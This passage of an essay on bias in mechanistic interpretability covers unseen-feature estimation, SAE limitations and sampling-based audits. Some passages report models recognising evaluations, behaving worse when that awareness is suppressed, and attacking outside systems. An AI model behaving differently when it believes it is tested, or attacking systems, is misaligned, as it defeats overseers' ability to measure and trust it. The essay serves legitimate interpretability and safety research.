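*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* explains that in large samples this is a lower bound, because any number of very rare species could exist without affecting the counts. *Saved in translation?*, which applies the method to lost medieval literature, argues that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate. In the best-known example, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated Shakespeare's words as species and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in his surviving works.

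A butterfly belongs to one species, but one SAE contains thousands of latents and one prompt can involve several mechanisms. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same formula works when each observation can contain several features. The number of features seen in exactly one of $n$ observations, divided by $n$, estimates how many new features the next observation will contain. In the nine Pythia SAEs, 103,000 latents were found in exactly one SAE. Dividing by 9, a tenth SAE should have about 11,500 latents that match none in the first nine.

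Ayed and colleagues assume that features appear independently, but an SAE has room for only a fixed number of latents, so one latent can exclude another. Eriksson extends many of the results to observations of limited size whose contents depend on one another, such as packs of trading cards that must each contain exactly one rare card. A prediction about a tenth SAE is therefore reasonable. It is weak evidence about the total number of features in the model, though, because some of the 11,500 latents may be new directions for features already found.

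Researchers could also apply these methods to circuits. Suppose they trace 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and find 400 different mechanisms, of which 150 appear on only one prompt and 50 on exactly two. They should expect 0.15 new mechanisms per additional prompt, and Chao's formula gives a total of at least 625 mechanisms.

False finds would distort both figures, because a mistake usually appears only once. Biologists who count microbes by sequencing DNA have this problem, since reading errors look like new species. According to Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, species seen once can make up more than 60% of a sample for this reason. They discard the observed $f_1$ and estimate it from the species that appear two, three and four times. A simple version of their estimate, which is itself a lower bound, is

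$$\tilde{f}_1 \approx \frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3}$$

In the example, this gives about 56 mechanisms instead of 150. The number found falls from 400 to 306, and the estimated total falls from 625 to about 337. So a few dozen doubtful circuits can change the conclusion more than hundreds of well-established ones.

None of these methods works for mechanisms with a detection rate of zero. Eriksson gives the example of animals that all live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either all of them or none. Nobody could predict how many are inside from any pattern in the animals found outside.

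### Testing components at random

Random selection avoids this bias if researchers can list everything they might select. They can list a model's neurons and attention heads, because its developers built them. With random selection, each has the same known chance of being chosen, however rarely it is active and however little variance it accounts for.

Suppose researchers fully test 300 random components and none affects the behaviour they are studying. If a fraction $p$ of all components did affect it, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is therefore about 1%. *Missing data as data* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which sets the upper bound at $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a single case.

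In a model with 100,000 components, an upper bound of 1% on the share that matter still allows for 1,000 of them. Known circuits can be much smaller, such as the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to identify indirect objects. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10 components matter, researchers would have to test about 26,000 at random and find none that do. To be equally confident that none matter, they would have to test 95,000. Random audits can therefore show that important components are uncommon, but they are a poor way to rule out a small circuit.

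The bound also depends on the quality of each test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns doctors against concluding that a drug is safe just because a trial recorded no harm, and asks how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. If an ablation test misses half of the important components because backup components compensate for their removal, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

### Bounding the effects of components that a search passed over

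*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to put an upper limit on the effect of every component that a fast search had ignored. The work starts from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, researchers can run a model on "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replace one neuron's activation with its value for Beijing. If the model becomes less likely to answer "Spain", the neuron contributes to that answer.

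Each of these tests requires a separate run of the model. A 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by assuming that the output changes in proportion to each activation's change. It needs only two forward runs and one backward run. Researchers can then test the highest-ranked components individually, which exposes false positives but not components that the estimate wrongly ranked low.

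Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons for such misses. First, an attention head may attend so strongly to one token that only a large change would make a difference. Second, a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in either makes the total look close to zero. They corrected for both, but some misses could remain.

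To limit the size of the remaining misses, they patched random subsets of components together. For each component $c$, they compared the average effect of the subsets that included it with the average effect of those that didn't:

$$\hat{I}(c) = \bar{I}_{\text{with } c} - \bar{I}_{\text{without } c}$$

Every run provides information about every component, so this takes much less computation than testing them separately. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at 90%, 99% or 99.9% confidence, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. In one test on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the search had missed a component with a fairly large effect, and the bound showed this reasonably early. In another, the search had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling as the team took more samples.

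The method assumes that the effect of patching several components is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Backup components violate this assumption. Many weak components can also have a large combined effect, even when the bound on each one is low. If each of a billion components could have an effect of up to 0.001, their combined effect could be as large as a million. Researchers can check for a large combined effect by patching all the low-ranked components at once.

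*Certified Circuits* (2026) provides a different guarantee. Its method runs a circuit search many times, each time leaving out random examples from the dataset. It labels each component certified in, certified out or undecided, depending on how consistently the runs include it. A certified label is guaranteed to stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. But if the search misses a component for the same reason in every run, that component can be certified out even though it is part of the circuit.

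*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses searches that start with the whole network and remove components for as long as the behaviour remains. One version guarantees that every component left at the end is necessary. But if either of two attention heads can supply the answer, this search will remove one and then find that the other is necessary. The result meets the guarantee but is not a complete list of what produces the behaviour in the model, because it omits the backup head.

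### Using upper limits

The components whose effects Kramár and colleagues bounded form a censored sample, because researchers know that each one exists and that its effect is below some limit. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, uses such limits. When a patient is still alive at the end of a study, for example, researchers know only that the survival time exceeds some value. For weak signals, the true value lies below the limit instead of above it.

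Suppose researchers test five components. They measure effects of 8, 5 and 2, and obtain upper limits of 6 and 3 for the other two because they tested those on fewer prompts. Each component starts with a weight of one fifth. The component with a limit of 6 could resemble any of the three that lie lower, so its weight is divided equally among them. The component with a limit of 3 then passes all its weight to the measured effect of 2:

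| Measured effect | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 2 | 53% |

The estimated average effect is 4.0. The procedure used to estimate it is equivalent to the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard method for survival times. Ignoring the two limits would give 5.0, and counting both components as zero would give 3.0.

Redistributing the weight of undetected components works only if their detection limits are unrelated to their true effects, as when researchers run out of time on randomly chosen components. The components outside Kramár and colleagues' top 1,024 don't meet this condition, because the search ranked them low based on their estimated effects. Each limit is still a valid upper bound on its component's effect, but redistributing the weight would require assumptions about the effects below the limit.

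Researchers need independent evidence that an undetected feature exists before they can set an upper limit on it. Claude 3 Sonnet's ability to list all of London's boroughs, for example, doesn't establish that it had a separate feature for each one.

### Do features exist independently of the tool?

There may be no definite number of features that a tool has missed, because the way the tool divides up the activations may determine what counts as a feature. Stars, by contrast, exist whether or not a telescope detects them, and two astronomers can agree on how many they have seen.

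Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE latents could be a network's canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed information. Others made it worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in another form.

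To test whether latents could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two at a time. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an SAE size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

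Even when training runs differ, the latents they find aren't always artifacts of the tool. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable group only to about 8%. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group largely disappeared, so the stable latents reflect something the real model had learned.

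The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, and the latents pointed in different directions within it on each run. In such a case, only the plane exists independently of the tool, not the individual latents, and capture-recapture would count many features where there is one shared structure.

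Removing the unstable latents did little harm to GPT-2's ordinary predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower frequency, and the model's loss still rose much less than when they removed the stable ones. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words, such as words beginning with "Tro". This is some evidence that what a single run misses is less important than what it finds. But the test covers only latents that at least one run found, and losing a rare behaviour would barely change the average loss.

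In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that basic units exist. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed dictionary, and that the data cover every combination of $K$ features at widely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least $2K$ features on some inputs, and that no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$.

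This is consistent with the example of colours and shapes, where nine latents used one at a time replace six used two at a time, because that replacement works only if each colour and shape always appear in the same proportion. If the strengths of blue and square vary independently, a single "blue square" latent can't reproduce both, since it has only one direction. Whether a language model has definite units therefore depends partly on how its features vary and on whether its activations are exact sparse sums.

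The theory also predicts that an SAE that is too small will recover the most common features if its sparsity level is suitable, and that larger SAEs will keep those features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. For a latent that detects words starting with "a", accuracy dropped as the SAEs grew, as splitting would suggest, but recovered at the largest sizes. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so some apparent dependence on the tool may come from a poor choice of sparsity.

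These results weaken the claim that SAE features are arbitrary, at least for common features in embedding models. They don't show the same for the internal activations of a model that generates text, and about 30% of the directions did not persist. If the theory is right, the features are real, but a limited SAE still finds the common ones first, so the selection problem remains.

More data alone will not settle the matter. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. This condition fails when several different sets of latents are equally good, as in the plane. Researchers also choose the number of latents in a list. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this number from the unknown number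 of features in the network.

### Counting effects on behaviour instead

Researchers can avoid counting features by measuring how much of a behaviour their tool accounts for. They first change the model's full activation, for example by replacing it with the activation from a contrasting prompt, and record the total change in behaviour, $\Delta_{\text{total}}$. They then change only the part that the tool's latents represent and record $\Delta_{\text{found}}$. The share of the effect that the tool misses is

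$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{found}}}{\Delta_{\text{total}}}$$

If the full change lowers the probability of an answer by 50 percentage points and the part captured by the latents lowers it by 30, the tool misses 40% of the effect. This result is the same whether the SAE represents a blue square with one latent or two, as long as researchers change all of them together. Qian and Scherrer's test of the "English direction" was similar. It didn't require deciding how many features the direction contained, and it showed that the selected latents missed almost the whole effect.

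This answers much of the objection, because a model's outputs don't depend on any interpretability tool. But the share still depends on the experiment. A different contrasting prompt can change it, and when one mechanism backs up another, the shares for separate mechanisms may not add up to 100%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of patching a component often differs significantly from other measures of its importance. A share is therefore meaningful only for a stated behaviour, change and set of prompts.

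Researchers also need a list of behaviours, which may itself be incomplete. The methods for estimating unseen species can help. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) treats each item of knowledge that a language model expresses, such as a theorem, as a species, and uses the items that appear only once or twice to estimate how much more the model knows. This method requires no SAE, but each item must have some chance of appearing in the sample. A behaviour that depends on a secret phrase could be absent from a million randomly chosen conversations and, by the rule of three, still occur in up to three in every million, or 3,000 in every billion.

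## Would other tools or research habits reduce the bias?

A new tool reduces the bias only if it finds kinds of mechanism that older tools missed. Lower average reconstruction error doesn't show this, because an SAE can lower its error just by representing common features more accurately.

### Training on a narrow domain

Giving a feature its own latent reduces the SAE's loss by roughly $p\,m^2$, and researchers can raise the frequency $p$ by choosing different training text. If a disease comes up once in ten million tokens of web text and once in 20,000 tokens of medical text, switching to medical text makes that reduction 500 times as large.

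*Resurrecting the Salmon* tests this by training SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs. The latents also seem to differ. Examples from the medical SAE include latents for taste, infectious mononucleosis and an enzyme that distinguishes types of bacteria, while those from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often", forms of "get", and "a" and "an". But the paper lists only about ten latents for each. One of the medical latents responds to "lapse" in both "prolapse of the mitral valve" and "uterine prolapse", so it may represent a word fragment rather than a medical concept.

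Researchers could get more convincing evidence by listing diseases, recording how often each occurs in ordinary text, and checking which ones have a latent in each SAE, as Templeton and colleagues did for chemical elements.

A medical SAE lacks latents for whatever is missing from its training text. For example, exam questions contain few refusals, so an SAE trained on them is unlikely to learn a latent for refusing, even though a model's answer to a real patient might depend on one. The paper tests its SAEs only on medical text, so we don't know how much they miss.

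### Retrieving text about rare concepts

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a way to specialise an SAE in a subject without a large collection of text on it. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection. They then trained an existing SAE for Gemma 2B further on the retrieved text. Retrieving text by meaning worked better than matching keywords, because the SAE trained on keyword matches did poorly on physics text in a different format.

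They also checked whether the SAE had learned rarer features. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens it promoted most strongly in the model's output, then counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on general text. Unlike average reconstruction error, this measure compares detection at different token frequencies, although promoting a word is not quite the same as representing a concept.

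In a case study, Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed the latents that contributed most to this reliance, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They had further trained the specialised SAEs on 8 million tokens, retrieved using only five biographies as examples.

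| SAEs used | Accuracy overall | Accuracy for the worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of the latents | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of the latents | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With full-size SAEs, specialisation raised accuracy for the worst group by 12.5 percentage points, but by only 0.5 points when Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing the latents. The general SAEs had evidently captured enough of the gender information for retraining to close almost all of the gap. For the smaller SAEs, the gain was over 30 points with or without retraining, as the formula predicts, because the choice of training text matters most when latents are scarce.

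The experiment also used labels that separate gender from profession to decide which latents to remove. Someone looking for an unknown bias wouldn't have such labels, so the experiment shows that the specialised latents help remove a known bias, but not that they would reveal an unknown one.

### Giving more weight to large errors

Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the loss itself, though this played no part in the 12.5-point gain. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$ out of $N$, the tilted loss is

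$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is approximately the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the largest single loss. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. Ordinary training gives the badly reconstructed token 1% of the influence on the next update. That share rises to 36% with $t = 1$ and 97% with $t = 2$.

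In a test with a very small language model and only 64 latents, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly increased the average error. Anyone who compared the two SAEs by average reconstruction would have chosen the one trained without tilting, which was worse at rare tokens. Tilting also produced broader latents, which cover more concepts but give less precise control over any one of them. Tilting takes more computation and can make training unstable.

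Tilting emphasises large errors, which weak features never produce, so it doesn't help with them. It reduces the bias towards common features but probably increases the bias towards strong ones. It would also give more weight to text that is hard to reconstruct for uninteresting reasons, such as garbled characters.

### Learning rare features faster

BeFOND, a natural-gradient method proposed by Vafaii and colleagues, changes how fast the SAE learns from the training text without changing the text itself. Ordinary gradient descent is slow to correct the directions of rare features. By the time it has halved the error for a feature active on 10% of tokens, it has reduced the error for one active on 0.1% of tokens by only 0.7%. The natural gradient divides each update by an estimate of how often the features occur, alone and together. If the estimate is exactly right, both errors halve in the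 same time.

On the *SynthSAEBench* data, BeFOND reached an average $F_1$ of about 0.95 on the rarest quarter of features. But the dictionary in this test had 16,384 latents for 16,384 features, enough for each feature to have its own. Faster learning doesn't change which features reduce the loss most, so a dictionary that is too small could still leave out the rare ones.

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 524,288 latents, its best single latent identified concepts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best standard SAE they trained on the same data. On a test of changing one fact about something while preserving others, it scored 0.827 against 0.748. BeFOND also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs mostly levelled off. The improvement could have come from using the extra latents to find rarer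 features or from better latents for common concepts, since neither test separates rare concepts from common ones.

BeFOND currently takes 12–14 times as long to train as a standard SAE. It has no encoder and instead infers which features are present over repeated steps, with features competing to explain the same evidence. It also treats each feature as either absent or present at a fixed strength, so a feature whose strength varies a lot might need several latents.

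### Tools with different blind spots

All these methods reconstruct activations from a dictionary of directions, so they share some of the SAE's limitations. With a supervised probe, a concept's rarity in ordinary text hardly matters, because researchers can write a thousand examples of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. As described earlier, probes also usually detect chosen concepts better than SAE latents do. But probes have different limitations: they find only what someone thinks to look for, and they can pick up information that the model never uses.

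Researchers could also study neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely, although researchers have long considered them too mixed to interpret. If so, researchers could combine neurons with the random testing described earlier, and there would be no reconstruction error. They could still miss rare functions, though. For example, one neuron in the paper responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second use for tornadoes, which a description based on typical examples would miss.

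Several newer tools translate activations into words. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that reviews safety papers, describes two of them. Natural language autoencoders produce readable descriptions of activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed that the model was aware of being evaluated, although its output did not mention this. Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how activations at a middle layer influence the model's later output and uses this to list the concepts the activations represent.

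These tools don't need a latent for each concept, but they work best for concepts that the model could put into words. The newsletter contrasts the concepts that the Jacobian lens finds, which carry multi-step reasoning, with more automatic processing. An automatic mechanism, such as one that tracks the length of a line, could be important and still never appear in a verbal description. And if natural language autoencoders learn to rebuild an activation from its description, as the name implies, the descriptions may favour whatever accounts for most of the variance, as SAEs do.

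Descriptions can also sound plausible but be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Researchers can check an SAE latent's label against thousands of texts where the latent is active, but a sentence about a single activation is harder to check. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved Jacobian lens that filters out spurious words and mostly ignores groups of activations that give poor results. This filtering should raise purity, but it could lower completeness if some of the readouts that look wrong are just unfamiliar.

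Using several tools together helps most when they miss different concepts. If a description mentions a concept for which the SAE has no latent, researchers can train a probe for that concept and test whether changing the activation along the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. This would guard against hallucinated concepts and identify more concepts that the SAE missed.

### Choosing problems by their usefulness

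Two of the best-known interpretability teams have changed how they choose what to study. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends starting with a safety problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team believes it made significant mistakes in 2024 by judging its SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, because it could not tell from a given level of error what the SAEs could do.

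Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be different. Still, a very simple tool had found something that clearly affected an important result.

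Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable parts, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. Another is that the company needs to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to help monitor models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team still does some basic research.

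Starting with a problem removes one source of bias, because researchers no longer choose topics based on what their tools can detect. It also makes failures more informative, because a team that fails to explain an incident knows that it has missed a mechanism. In the terms used for astronomical surveys, the sample becomes censored instead of truncated, because researchers know which cases are missing an explanation. Other researchers can learn from these failures only if the team publishes them.

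But working on observed problems replaces the old bias with a new one. Researchers will find mechanisms behind behaviour that someone has already noticed, and they will tend to prefer behaviour that is easy to score. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's change, warns that the more researchers optimise for a stand-in task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Under an 18-month horizon, researchers are unlikely to choose a mechanism that will cause trouble only in three years, or one that leaves no visible trace in current tests. Trying simple methods first has a similar effect, since nobody needs to look for the full mechanism once a probe has solved the task.

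One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers some support for this, crediting the discovery of induction heads, which copy repeated patterns, with helping to improve a different family of language models. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues don't claim that more ambitious research should stop, and the field has reason to keep both approaches because they probably miss different things.

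### Drawing prompts at random

With any tool, researchers can avoid the bias of hand-picked prompts by sampling prompts from a defined population and reporting every attempt. Real conversations are a good population. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises work in which replaying conversations from a deployed model gave more accurate measurements of its misbehaviour.

Reporting a denominator is useful even when the prompts are artificial. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of 129 multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to latents for harm and refusal that together reduced attention to the correct answer, and pushing one refusal latent in the opposite direction raised accuracy to 93%. Because the study gives the total, readers can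 calculate that the model got about 67 questions wrong and that the intervention corrected about 58 of them and left about nine, assuming it didn't make any correct answers wrong. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the figures don't measure how often this mechanism operates in real conversations.

Serious behaviour is rare, so a purely random sample would contain very little of it. Researchers can deliberately sample more of it, as long as they know how likely each response was to be selected and weight the results accordingly.

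Suppose a company wants to know how often attribution graphs can explain what its assistant writes. It takes a million responses from one month and uses an inexpensive classifier to flag those that might involve deception or forbidden actions. The last column contains invented results:

| Group | Responses | Sample | Chance of selection | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 600,000 | 150 | 1 in 4,000 | 60 (40%) |
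| Long conversations | 390,000 | 150 | 1 in 2,600 | 15 (10%) |
| Flagged responses | 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 50 | 20 (10%) |

A simple random sample of 500 would include about five flagged responses, too few to estimate their success rate with any precision. With 200 flagged responses, that rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The team traced 19% of the whole sample, but weighting each group by its share of the million responses gives an overall estimate of 28%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

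The classifier will miss some serious responses, but they remain in the other two groups and still have a known chance of selection. If the sample includes one from the short conversations, it counts as 4,000 serious responses, so the estimated total would be very imprecise.

Before starting, the team would need to fix a rule for choosing which token to explain, a time limit for each attempt and a definition of success. It would also need to estimate how often its reviewers accept a meaningless graph, which it could do by mixing in 50 graphs with shuffled labels. If the reviewers accepted five of these, their false-acceptance rate would be about 10%. The 10% success rates for long and flagged conversations would then be no better than chance. Correcting for false acceptances would lower the rate for short conversations from 40% to about 33%, assuming that reviewers accept every sound graph.

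To test each explanation, the team would then write down what should happen when it suppresses certain latents, draw 20 new responses from the same group, and check how often the prediction holds. It would publish the size of each group, the number of attempts, the reason for each failure, the share of correct predictions, and the results for the shuffled graphs.

The team could also use the same sample to compare tools. If they traced all 500 responses again with a specialised transcoder, they might be able to explain 30 that they couldn't explain with the general one, but no longer be able to explain 10 others. Comparing those two groups would show how the new tool had changed which kinds of response the team could explain, even if both tools had the same reconstruction error.

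### Costs, and the case for chosen examples

At three hours per graph, tracing 500 responses and reviewing 50 shuffled graphs would take 1,650 hours, or about a year of one person's work, before any tests on fresh data. Most of the responses would be ordinary, and the team would spend much of its time on failed attempts to explain them. Researchers outside the company probably couldn't access its conversations and would have to use a public collection, which might be quite different.

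Researchers also have good reasons to keep choosing examples. One well-tested case is enough to show that a mechanism exists. People also need simple cases to check whether a new method works. Sometimes the best choice is a known failure, like the prompts that Anthropic's team used to test the extension to attention, which would have taken longer to find by random sampling. And a company that wants to know why its model attacked a real computer system has to study that particular incident.

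Random sampling is most useful for claims about how common something is or how often a method works. Researchers who still choose their own examples can log every prompt they try. This would take only a few minutes a day and would let readers see how many prompts failed for each published success.
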